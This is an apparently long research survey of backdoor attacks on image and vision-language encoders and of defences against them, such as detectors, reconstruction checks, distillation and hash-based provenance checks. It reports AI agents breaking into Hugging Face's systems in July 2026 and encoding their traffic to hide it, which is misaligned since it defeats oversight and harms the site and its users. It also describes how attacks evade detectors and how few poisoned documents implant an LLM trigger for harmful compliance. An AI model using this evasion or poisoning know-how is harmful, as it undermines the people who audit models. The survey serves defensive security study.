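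*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* presents BadVision, an attack on vision-language models that keeps triggered embeddings concentrated. On the CLIP and EVA encoders, DECREE flagged BadEncoder but gave BadVision scores of 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders. DECREE works partly because a typical backdoored encoder also responds too strongly to patterns other than the real trigger. BadVision's encoder responds strongly to the real trigger but responds to other patterns much as a clean encoder would. Concentrated embeddings can therefore be very hard to find without the trigger.

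The attack in *DSBA* uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image, contrary to DECREE's assumption. In 2023 such triggers had hardly worked on encoders, but DSBA's success rates were between 93.14% and 99.67%. DECREE's scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.36, all above the threshold. On encoders trained on STL-10, Beatrix classified 97.20% of inputs correctly with BadEncoder but only 48.45% with DSBA. It flagged 22 of 502 clean inputs but only 4 of 497 inputs with the DSBA trigger.

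Two studies tested DECREE in federated learning, where many participants train a shared encoder without pooling their data. In *IPBA* (2025), which uses triggers that people can't easily see, every score was above 0.1. In *HPE* (2026), the server scanned the participants' encoders and excluded any that DECREE flagged, but DECREE missed the backdoored ones.

All these results come from researchers presenting a new attack, who have little incentive to adjust a detector to catch it. The fixed threshold also weakens some of the comparisons, because clean scores vary between kinds of encoder. A score of 0.15 counts as evading detection in DSBA, but it might be suspiciously low if clean encoders of the same kind scored much higher. Even so, several groups have found that DECREE misses attacks outside its original assumptions, so these failures are unlikely to be due to a flaw in one experiment.

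*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to the defences' assumptions. Some defences expect visible coloured patches, some need clean data similar to the encoder's training data, and some expect triggered embeddings to have an unusual local density. The *DEFUSE* detector generates a new picture from each embedding and checks whether it shows the same kind of thing as the original. For a cat picture containing the trigger, the new picture might show a truck. The detector relies on this mismatch between the picture and its embedding, which an attacker can't remove without also removing the backdoor's effect.

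### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if few encoders have backdoors. Nobody knows how common backdoors are among published encoders, so suppose for illustration that the figure is one in 1,000. Suppose also that a scanner flags 95% of backdoored encoders (its sensitivity) and 5% of clean ones (its false-alarm rate). A website that scans 100,000 encoders would get these results:

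| Encoders | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 | 94,910 |

The probability that a flagged encoder has a backdoor is

95 / 5,090 ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. The other 98% of flagged encoders are clean. A flag has still raised the probability from 0.1% to nearly 2%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation against the publisher.

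Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the scanner caught all 100 backdoored encoders, only about 2% of the encoders it flagged would have backdoors. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the flagged encoders would have backdoors. With the 99.1% sensitivity and 1.8% false-alarm rate from Feng and colleagues' test, the share would be about 5%. The 98.9% accuracy in that test makes scanning look far more reliable, partly because three-quarters of the encoders tested had backdoors.

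How likely a flag is to be right also depends on where the encoder came from. If one in 20 encoders from a suspicious source had a backdoor, the original scanner's flag would be right half the time.

Passing the scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000, but only for attacks that the scanner catches 95% of the time. DECREE flagged none of the ten DRUPE encoders and none of the ten clean ones, so in that test a pass gave no evidence against a DRUPE backdoor.

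If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged an encoder, the probability of a backdoor would rise to about 27%, provided the two scanners' mistakes were independent. Running the same scanner twice wouldn't achieve this, because a clean encoder with an unusually low score would probably get a low score again.

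## Comparing with other models, filtering inputs and repairing the encoder

DECREE and Beatrix examine only the suspect encoder's embeddings, and DRUPE evades both by making triggered embeddings look statistically normal. But a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a trigger sticker is added, so several newer defences compare the embedding with other evidence about the picture, such as a second encoder's embedding.

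### Comparing embeddings from independent encoders

The Platonic Representation Defense, from June 2026, starts from the hypothesis that large encoders learn to represent images similarly even when different groups train them separately. It measured how closely eight models agreed on which pictures are most alike. Models with different designs and training methods agreed substantially, while untrained copies of the same designs scored below 0.01, so the agreement comes from training. If a suspect encoder places a picture among trucks and two trusted encoders place it among cats, the disagreement is a warning of a possible backdoor.

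Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly, because the lists have different lengths and their numbers have different meanings. The defender therefore trains a separate network to convert them all to a common form. Write h₀ for the converted embedding from the suspect encoder and h₁ to h_K for those from K trusted reference encoders. The score is

agreement = α × [cos(h₀, h₁) + … + cos(h₀, h_K)] / K + β

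where training sets the numbers α and β, and α is positive. The negative of this score is called the energy, so a high energy means disagreement. With two references, α = 10 and β = −4, cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 give an agreement score of 4. Similarities of 0.1 and −0.1 give −4, and a defender with a threshold of 0 would flag the picture.

The network learns only from clean pictures. For each picture, training uses one matched set, in which all the embeddings come from that picture, and four mismatched sets, which mix embeddings from different pictures. The network learns to score matched sets high and mismatched sets low. The defender needs trusted encoders and clean pictures, but not labels, triggered examples or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

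### What the mutual-information guarantee covers

The defence comes with a guarantee based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In theory, the best energy is −ln p(suspect embedding | reference embeddings), which is large when the suspect embedding is improbable given the references. *The Platonic Defense* proves that, for this energy,

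average energy of mismatched sets − average energy of matched sets ≥ mutual information

Suppose each encoder could output only "truck" or "cat", the two were equally common, and the suspect encoder and a single reference agreed on 90% of clean pictures. Agreement would have an energy of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 and disagreement −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303. The average energy for embeddings of the same picture would be 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325. Embeddings of two random pictures would agree half the time, so their average energy would be about 1.204. The difference is 0.879, and the mutual information is 0.368. If the two encoders' outputs were unrelated, the mutual information would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee.

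In the theorem, a "mismatched" pair is the embedding of one clean picture and the reference embeddings of another, chosen at random. But the attacker chooses where a triggered embedding goes, so its mismatch isn't random. If the trigger makes the suspect encoder embed huskies as wolves, the reference embeddings of a husky may fit "wolf" quite well, and the energy could be almost as low as for a clean picture. The theorem doesn't limit how often this happens, and it doesn't cover triggered embeddings unlike those of any clean picture.

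A second result concerns individual pictures. Let γ be the difference between the two averages and κ a measure of how widely energies vary around their average. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the share of mismatched sets that the defender misses and the share of matched sets that set off a false alarm are each at most

exp(−γ² / (8κ²))

In one experiment γ was 3.24. If κ were 0.5, the limit would be about 0.5%, which would be a strong guarantee. However, the only value of κ that the paper derives without measurement is half the width of the range in which the energies lie. With that value, the limit can't fall below exp(−0.5), or about 61%, because γ can't exceed the width of the range. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the energies vary much less than their range allows, and the evidence for the defence comes mainly from its experiments.

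### Detection and repair with trusted references

*The Platonic Defense* tested its defence against seven attacks on DINO, including BadEncoder and DRUPE, and two on CLIP. DINO is an image encoder that learns without labels. The reference models were DINOv2, a later encoder in the same family, and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. AUC is the probability that a random triggered picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.94 on DINO and 0.95 on CLIP. These are good results, but a user can't tell from an AUC how many clean pictures the defence would reject at a usable threshold, and the paper gives no false-alarm rates.

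A second version of the defence repairs embeddings instead of flagging them. A network learns to recover a clean embedding from a noisy copy using the references, and the user passes every embedding through this network. On the seven DINO attacks, repair reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. On CLIP, the attack success rate fell to zero, and accuracy was 64.03% on clean pictures and 54.80% on triggered ones.

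The embedding of a cat photo containing the trigger has little information about the cat, so most of the recovered accuracy must come from the references. A user who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could therefore build the classifier on one of them instead. Repairing the suspect encoder may still make sense if, for example, it specialises in medical scans and the references don't. For ordinary photographs, the obvious alternative is to discard it, and *The Platonic Defense* doesn't compare its repaired embeddings with those of a reference used alone.

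The reference encoders must also be clean. In a harder test, the attacker knew about the defence and had access to four of them. The effect depended mostly on whether SigLIP2 was among the backdoored encoders.

| Backdoored references (out of four) | Attack success rate, SigLIP2 clean | Attack success rate, SigLIP2 backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | – |
| One | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Two | 0.0% to 0.5% | 46.2% to 78.2% |
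| Three | 3.9% | 67.9% to 96.0% |
| Four | – | 100.0% |

Three clean references couldn't fully compensate for a backdoored SigLIP2, but a clean SigLIP2 almost compensated for three backdoored references, so the defence doesn't work like a majority vote. The repair network probably learned to rely on SigLIP2 because its embeddings were the most useful in training. Adding references therefore gives less protection than a user might expect from their number, and the user would have to test which ones the network depends on.

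### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

A defender can also check an embedding by reconstructing the picture from it, as the DEFUSE detector does. An earlier detector, DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025), trains a decoder to fill in a hidden part of the picture from the visible part and the suspect encoder's embedding. It flags pictures whose reconstructions differ too much from the originals, pixel by pixel. The defender needs pictures to train the decoder, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

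Chen and colleagues, who developed DEFUSE, argue that DeDe has two weaknesses. First, the decoder can often fill the gaps from the visible part of a picture alone and ignore the embedding. In a test on small pictures of road signs with a trigger four pixels wide, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, but the reconstructions looked much like the originals and DeDe's AUC fell to 82.4%. Second, pixel differences are a poor measure for larger pictures, because two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel. DeDe's original tests used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, while Chen and colleagues used 224 by 224.

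DEFUSE, from August 2026, compares content instead of pixels. The defender takes Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, and trains it further to produce pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. A trusted encoder φ, by default DINOv2, then compares the input x with the generated picture x̂:

score = cos(φ(x), φ(x̂))

DEFUSE flags the input if the score is below a threshold, 0.1 in most of the experiments. If the input shows a cat, a generated cat in a different pose can still score well, but a generated truck can't.

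Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks, including DRUPE. They report precision (the share of flagged pictures that carried the trigger) instead of the false-alarm rate (the share of clean pictures that were flagged). The false-alarm rates in the table were calculated from precision by assuming that half of the test pictures carried the trigger, which fits the weakest detectors' precision of about 50%.

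| Attack | Triggered pictures flagged by DeDe | Clean pictures flagged by DeDe | Triggered pictures flagged by DEFUSE | Clean pictures flagged by DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 85.3% | about 69% | 98.0% | about 8% |
| BadCLIP | 79.7% | about 75% | 92.2% | about 19% |
| BadEncoder | 69.2% | about 44% | 93.4% | about 17% |
| DRUPE | 38.1% | about 13% | 80.2% | about 14% |

DEFUSE was much better on all four attacks, and its result on DRUPE shows that a mismatch between an embedding and its picture can be detected even when the embeddings are spread normally. But it would still reject between one in twelve and one in five clean pictures. Chen and colleagues also ran the generator, trained on ordinary photographs, on other kinds of image. It flagged 2% and 10% of clean pictures in two sets of aerial scenes, 8% in skin lesions and 17% in chest X-rays, and caught between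 80% and 97% of the triggered ones. False alarms are probably most common for crowded or ambiguous scenes, which scored lowest among clean pictures.

The best threshold also varied between datasets. Chen and colleagues found that a user could estimate it from the average similarity between pictures and their reconstructions, but that average explained only about two-thirds of the variation.

DEFUSE did less well when triggered pictures were rare. Chen and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which 1% of the pictures were poisoned, allowing it to remove up to 10% of the data. It found 92.6% of the poisoned pictures for the Carlini and Terzis attack but only 39.4% for BadEncoder. After cleaning, BadEncoder still succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% without cleaning. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 pictures known to be clean raised the share found to at least 99.8% for all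 four attacks in this test, but many users don't have that many verified pictures.

An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add another small change to the picture, computed to make the reconstruction match. This lowered the AUC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the input brought it back to 0.90. Contaminating the defender's training data with 30,000 malicious pictures among roughly 900,000 hardly changed detection.

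Reconstruction detects false embeddings better than it recovers the correct ones. *The Platonic Defense* tried to repair embeddings from a BadEncoder model by adjusting them until DeDe's decoder could reconstruct the picture well. The attack success rate fell close to zero only when clean accuracy dropped from 88.4% to below 2%, and accuracy on triggered pictures never exceeded 0.2%. DEFUSE can replace a suspicious picture with a generated one, which reduced the success rates of two attacks on CLIP to 8.0% and 0.0%. But the classifier then labelled only 22.0% and 28.4% of the triggered pictures correctly, less than half its accuracy on clean pictures.

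### Covering the picture piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS*, from March 2026, needs no trusted model and no additional pictures. It relies on the way a trigger dominates an embedding. Covering small parts of a clean photograph one after another changes its embedding gradually. With a triggered photograph, covering parts of the cat makes almost no difference at first, because the trigger alone determines the embedding. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps to something more like a cat's.

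The method divides the picture into 256 squares, covers them in random order and records the embedding after each step. It stops when three-quarters of the squares are covered, because by then even clean embeddings change abruptly. It then calculates the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant s:

radius = s × average distance

Embeddings within this radius of each other can join the same cluster, and the method treats more than one cluster in the sequence as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the first five embeddings are 0.01 apart for a clean picture and 0.001 apart for a triggered one. With s = 5, the radii are 0.05 and 0.005. If the clean sequence moves in steps of about 0.02, it forms one cluster, while a jump of 0.3 splits the triggered sequence into two.

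*BackdoorIDS* reports the following results on four attacks, one of them tested on two versions of CLIP. In the test sets, 5% of the pictures contained a trigger.

| Attack | Triggered pictures flagged by DeDe | Clean pictures flagged by DeDe | Triggered pictures flagged by BackdoorIDS | Clean pictures flagged by BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 89.01% | 18.50% | 95.78% | 17.38% |
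| DRUPE | 69.94% | 20.94% | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP (ResNet) | 70.20% | 25.26% | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP (transformer) | 55.12% | 27.97% | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | 7.00% | 29.68% | 97.00% | 23.78% |

DeDe did better against BadEncoder here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, probably because these pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. Against BadVision, whose faint trigger covers the whole picture, DeDe flagged clean pictures four times as often as triggered ones. BackdoorIDS caught 97% of the triggered pictures, so it isn't limited to triggers in one corner.

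The false alarms are a serious problem. If one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, BackdoorIDS with the transformer version of CLIP would raise about 270 false alarms for every triggered picture it caught. When each rejected clean picture is counted as an error, clean accuracy fell from 79.11% to 65.69% in the BadEncoder test and from 61.39% to 46.92% with that version of CLIP. For DRUPE, *BackdoorIDS* reports a fall from 74.99% to 55.95%, but its counts of accepted and rejected pictures imply that accuracy fell to about 64%.

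Using 64 larger squares instead of 256 improved the trade-off. On the transformer version of CLIP, false alarms dropped from 25.76% to 6.67%, while the share of triggered pictures caught fell from 95.84% to 86.4%. A company might accept the higher false-alarm rate if people reviewed the flagged pictures, but probably not if the system were fully automatic.

BackdoorIDS missed 109 of the 632 DRUPE pictures, but the backdoor worked on only about half of those. It failed more seriously under strong JPEG compression, where it stopped detecting BadCLIP on the transformer version of CLIP altogether. The experiments also don't include an attacker who trains the encoder to avoid a sudden jump.

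### Scanning the text encoder of a vision-language model

All the methods so far in this section look for triggers in pictures. An attacker can also alter the text encoder of a model such as CLIP, so that it returns the embedding of "cat" for any sentence that contains a trigger word. This affects zero-shot classification, image search and image generators that use the text encoder.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found that such a trigger makes the outputs for all the tokens in a sentence unusually similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. Most of the attention in a clean text encoder goes to the marker at the start of the sentence, but in a backdoored one it moves to the trigger, whose meaning then spreads to the other tokens.

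Their scanner, AMDET, searches for an input that causes this effect. Trying every trigger would take too long, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. AMDET instead inserts an artificial vector after the start marker and adjusts it by optimisation, as DECREE does with a patch in a picture. The defender needs the model's weights, but not the trigger, the target, the training data or a downstream task. A scan takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

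In OpenAI's original CLIP, Wang and colleagues found vectors that nobody had planted but that had the same effect as a backdoor. A scanner that only checks whether some input can control the embedding would therefore flag a clean and widely used model. To avoid such false alarms, AMDET examines how quickly the effect weakens when the vector changes slightly, which differs between natural and planted cases.

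On 3,600 clean and backdoored models, AMDET had an F1 score of 89.90%, which is compatible with quite different error rates. If half of the models were clean, AMDET could have caught 90% of the backdoored models and flagged 10% of the clean ones, or caught every backdoored model and flagged 22% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues also report that AMDET resisted attackers who knew how it worked.

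AMDET was tested only on fixed text triggers that work in every sentence. BadEncoder, DRUPE and TransTroj alter the image encoder, so a clean result from AMDET is no evidence that a model is free of these attacks. CLIP-Inspector fills some of this gap. It detected Jin and colleagues' dormant backdoors in CLIP, but that test included only five backdoored models and gave no false-alarm rate.

### Copying the encoder without its backdoor

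A user who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it while keeping the useful things the encoder has learned. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Its method, MIMIC, starts with a new encoder, the student, that has the same design as the suspect encoder, the teacher, but random weights. The student trains on clean images to produce embeddings like the teacher's.

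This should work because a student that imitates the teacher only on clean pictures has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. Repairs that start from the suspect encoder's own weights lack this advantage. Han and colleagues adapted NAD, an earlier distillation method whose teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, and found that the copy kept much of the backdoor. They also tried to remove the backdoor by training against the trigger that DECREE reconstructs. The reconstructed trigger was good enough to identify a backdoored encoder, but too different from the real trigger to remove the backdoor completely.

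MIMIC also has the student imitate the teacher's internal layers, and gives more weight to layers whose output has more mutual information with the final embedding. Han and colleagues prove that this mutual information can't decrease from one layer to the next, and conclude that useful knowledge is concentrated near the end of the network. But the proof applies to any chain of layers, even when the pictures contain the trigger, so it doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from the backdoor.

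In their measurements, mutual information rose through the layers for clean pictures and stayed negligible for triggered ones. This would be expected if the triggered embeddings were nearly identical, as BadEncoder's are, because a nearly constant output carries almost no information. The difference might be much smaller with DRUPE, which spreads the triggered embeddings out. That would weaken the explanation more than the method, since MIMIC calculates its weights from clean pictures.

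In experiments with two attacks, two pre-training datasets and three downstream tasks, MIMIC lowered attack success rates more than seven other methods did, while using less than 5% of the clean data. It has no false-alarm rate because it doesn't detect backdoors, but applying it to a clean encoder still lowers accuracy. The student learns about the teacher only through the clean pictures, so it will probably lose the most accuracy on subjects they don't cover. A larger collection would reduce the loss, but for an encoder like CLIP, 5% of the original data would be 20 million pictures, which few users can collect and train on.

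When Jin and colleagues tested MIMIC on Poison-then-Hide, part of the backdoor returned after fine-tuning, even with a clean reference encoder as the teacher. A student that started from random weights and never saw the trigger should have had no backdoor to recover, so Jin and colleagues may have implemented MIMIC differently from Han and colleagues.

### TransTroj and dormant backdoors

The experiments on the Platonic defence, DEFUSE and BackdoorIDS all included DRUPE, but none included TransTroj or a dormant backdoor. TransTroj might be harder for the Platonic defence and DEFUSE to detect, because its trigger is optimised against one clean encoder, and such patterns sometimes affect other encoders too. If the trigger also moved the reference embeddings towards the target class, the disagreement that both methods look for would shrink. BackdoorIDS doesn't use a reference, and its good result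 on BadVision, which also optimises a pattern across the whole picture, suggests that it might catch TransTroj too.

A dormant backdoor may cause no disagreement with reference models and no sudden jump in the embedding until the user fine-tunes the encoder, so the user would have to check the fine-tuned version. For the Platonic defence and DEFUSE, this means retraining the comparison network or the image generator, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings they learned from. A fine-tuned encoder may also disagree with general-purpose reference models even without a backdoor, because it has learned to emphasise what matters for the user's task. DeDe did poorly in Jin and colleagues' test on dormant backdoors.

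### Trusted models and running costs

Two of these defences depend on DINOv2, and Jin and colleagues showed experimentally that an attacker can plant a dormant backdoor in a copy of it. DEFUSE also needs a clean image generator. An attacker would have to know or guess which references a defender uses, but only a few public encoders are good enough. References trained on web images could also share a weakness if someone had poisoned pages that several companies collected.

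Filtering also adds computation for every input. BackdoorIDS runs each picture through the encoder about 190 times. On one graphics card, this took 0.03 seconds for small pictures and 0.2 seconds with CLIP. At 0.2 seconds per picture, a service that receives a million pictures a day would need two or three more cards running continuously. With LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, the check took 3.2 seconds, about a third of the 9.9 seconds the model takes to answer.

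The Platonic defence has to run two additional encoders and a comparison network of 12 wide layers. By a standard estimate, that network has about 340 million weights, several times as many as the encoder the defence protected in the DINO tests. The repair version of the defence runs such a network dozens of times for each picture. DEFUSE generates a new picture for each input, which takes 20 to 30 steps of a large image generator. This extra computation is manageable for a hospital that examines a few hundred scans a day, but could be too slow for a camera that has to recognise road signs in real time.

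## How a backdoored model reaches users, and what provenance checks establish

An attacker can get a backdoored encoder to users by publishing it openly under their own account or by passing off an altered copy as a trusted publisher's model. They can also put poisoned examples where an honest publisher will collect training data, so that the publisher unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. Provenance checks establish who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. They are good at exposing false copies, but they reveal little about whether the publisher is dishonest or the training data was poisoned.

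BadEncoder, TransTroj and Poison-then-Hide require control of the weights, so they suit an attacker who publishes the model. An attacker with an unknown account has to persuade people to choose their model, perhaps by offering an encoder for a speciality such as medical scans, while one who impersonates a known publisher can rely on that publisher's reputation. An attacker can also poison a real publisher's training data so that the publisher releases the backdoored model under its own name, but this attacker doesn't control the training and can't test the backdoor before release.

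### Poisoning captioned pictures

CLIP and similar models learn from pictures and captions that software collects from the web, mostly without human review. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how few malicious examples an attacker would need. They trained CLIP-style models on a public collection of 3 million captioned pictures. Each poisoned example was a picture with a patch covering about half a percent of it and a caption about the target class. With 300 such examples, or 0.01% of the collection, the attack succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Poisoning caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

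The attacker has no labels to falsify. Contrastive training can bring a picture and its caption closer by moving either embedding, but the attacker needs the picture's embedding to move. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions so that changing how the encoder treats one patch would be simpler than changing the embeddings of all the captions.

After poisoning, two pictures with the patch had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures. Measuring success rates reliably took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis used this rise in similarity as a cheaper measure of the backdoor's strength:

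z = (average similarity with the patch − average similarity without it) / standard deviation without it

The paper describes 0.78 as five standard deviations above normal, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. The published formula is probably a misprint, because it divides by the variance, which would give a score of about 35 instead of 5.

By this measure, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in collections of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was just as strong in collections of up to a million pairs but weaker in larger ones. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. Models with 1 million weights never acquired the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did. OpenAI trained CLIP on over 100 times as many pairs as the largest collection tested, so the number of poisoned pairs needed to backdoor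 a model like CLIP is uncertain.

Some poisoned models were vulnerable in zero-shot classification but not with a linear probe, which matters to people who train their own classifiers. Carlini and Terzis do not establish why the results differ. One possible explanation is that poisoning moves triggered pictures towards the target captions, while the genuine pictures of the target class, which a linear probe learns from, lie elsewhere. The overview *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with providing the basis for similar attacks on federated learning and graph data.

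### Poisoning unlabelled pictures

Encoders that learn from pictures alone are also vulnerable, though the results vary more. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and pasted a trigger on half the pictures of one class, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the total. The trigger appeared only with that class, so the encoder learned to associate the two.

The researchers then trained linear probes on clean pictures and counted how many of 5,000 test pictures the probes wrongly assigned to the target class, averaging over ten target classes. With a poisoned encoder trained by the BYOL method, adding the trigger produced 1,442 such errors, compared with 15 for a clean encoder. With MoCo v2, the counts were 461 and 23. The poisoned encoders' errors amount to about 29% and 9% of the pictures from other classes, well below the success rates that attackers achieve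 by altering the weights directly. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the poisoned encoders.

With MoCo v2, poisoning 1% of the pictures produced 1,683 errors, while poisoning 0.05%, about 65 pictures, had almost no effect. The attack was also weak against a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Errors there rose only from 13 to 82. But the researchers fine-tuned the whole autoencoder instead of training a linear probe, so either the training method or the fine-tuning could explain the result.

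Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, got much better results from the same number of poisoned pictures. Each poisoned picture shows an image with the trigger next to an image of the target class. Contrastive training compares two random crops of each picture. When one crop contains the trigger and the other contains the target class, the publisher's own training does much the same as L₀ in BadEncoder's objective.

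The table shows attack success rates on the 100-class subset of ImageNet for four training methods, with a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. It includes BadEncoder for comparison, although BadEncoder requires the attacker to control the training.

| Training method | Earlier poisoning attack | Noisy Alignment | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 71.4% | 98.4% |
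| SimSiam | 51.2% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 64.8% | 95.1% |

The "earlier poisoning attack" comes from *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. Its success rate with MoCo v2 was 50.9% here, but only about 9% in the original experiments. The encoders' clean accuracy also differed, at about 68% here and 50% in the original study, so the two teams evidently trained or tested them differently. An attacker who can't see the publisher's training set-up would find it hard to predict the success rate.

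Chen and colleagues also poisoned 250 of 50,000 image–caption pairs (0.5%, which the paper misstates as 0.05%). When they fine-tuned a public CLIP model on this data, the attack success rate was 100%. Someone who adapts a clean encoder using poisoned data can therefore republish it with a backdoor without knowing it.

A publisher can block Noisy Alignment by using larger crops, so that the two crops no longer separate the trigger from the target class. In one test this lowered the attack's success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%. Few publishers would accept that loss to guard against an attack they had no reason to suspect.

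### Poisoning language models

The success of a poisoning attack on a language model seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data, so a larger training set may not make the attack harder. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

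Models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1%, which in this case would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

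Getting 250 documents into a training set may not be difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

The result agrees with Carlini and Terzis's finding that 300 poisoned pairs worked in both small and large collections. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier built on the model's embeddings would inherit a backdoor, or whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they backdoored a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate slowly fell as they continued training the model on clean text.

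They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They added poisoned examples to the data for an 8-billion-parameter model so that it would comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. A company that buys fine-tuning data from contractors could therefore introduce a backdoor into a model that was clean when downloaded.

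### Impersonation on a model-sharing website

In May 2026, a repository that impersonated OpenAI reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), it was downloaded about 244,000 times before it was removed. It installed a program on Windows computers that stole browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to other machines. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people ran the program, because automated systems also download files.

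The repository contained malicious code, which attacks the computer that runs it, whereas a backdoor in the weights changes only the model's answers. The incident is still relevant to embedding backdoors because it shows that a false copy can attract a large audience by using a familiar name. The same repository could have offered a working copy of CLIP with altered weights, and users would have had no stolen passwords to alert them.

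Known incidents probably overrepresent malicious code because it is easier to detect than an embedding backdoor. A program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere and often resembles other malware, so security software can look for those signs. A backdoored encoder performs the same kind of arithmetic as a clean one, and its user sees only an occasional wrong classification. Incident reports are therefore a poor guide to how common embedding backdoors are on public websites.

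An attacker may not need a lookalike name if a website lets new users register account names that former users have given up. Old programs, and people following old tutorials, could then download the attacker's files from an address that was once trustworthy.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Someone who breaks into a model-sharing website might be able to replace a genuine model without changing its name or publisher. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one (Fortune, 2026).

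Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, but describes the company's own container images and software packages as "verified clean". The first phrase means that investigators hadn't found signs of a change, while the second is stronger because it implies that they had checked the files.

Eleven days later Hugging Face published a longer report, which Willison (2026) describes as extremely detailed. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes. The published container images and packages also matched their expected digests, which are a kind of file fingerprint. The summary lists public models as unaffected but doesn't mention a similar comparison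 for their weights.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to publish one. Findings based on logs also depend on what investigators can read. The agents had encoded their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets investigators later found.

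Tampering with the weights still seems unlikely. The datasets the agents are known to have accessed contained solutions to cybersecurity challenges, and altering public encoders wouldn't have helped them get those. But the findings come from Hugging Face itself, and no outside forensic team had confirmed them when noze wrote its summary.

### What a matching hash shows

Users can check some models for themselves. A cryptographic hash, or digest, is a short string that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits. The probability that a different file would have the same hash by chance is about

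1 / 2^256 ≈ 9 × 10^−78

and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file on purpose. If a user recorded a model's hash before the breach began on 9 July and the file on the website still has the same hash, nobody has altered that file.

Comparing hashes is a far more sensitive way to detect changes than testing the model. Changing even a single word's vector, as in Yang and colleagues' attack on BERT, would produce a completely different hash. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the attacker's method to detect the change.

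However, a match shows only that two files are the same. If the publisher released a backdoored model, every faithful copy will have the right hash. The user also needs to get the expected hash from a source that the attacker doesn't control. A fake repository can display the correct hash of its own altered file, and an intruder who replaces a model may be able to replace the hash next to it. Better sources are the publisher's own website, a scientific paper or a copy that a colleague downloaded earlier.

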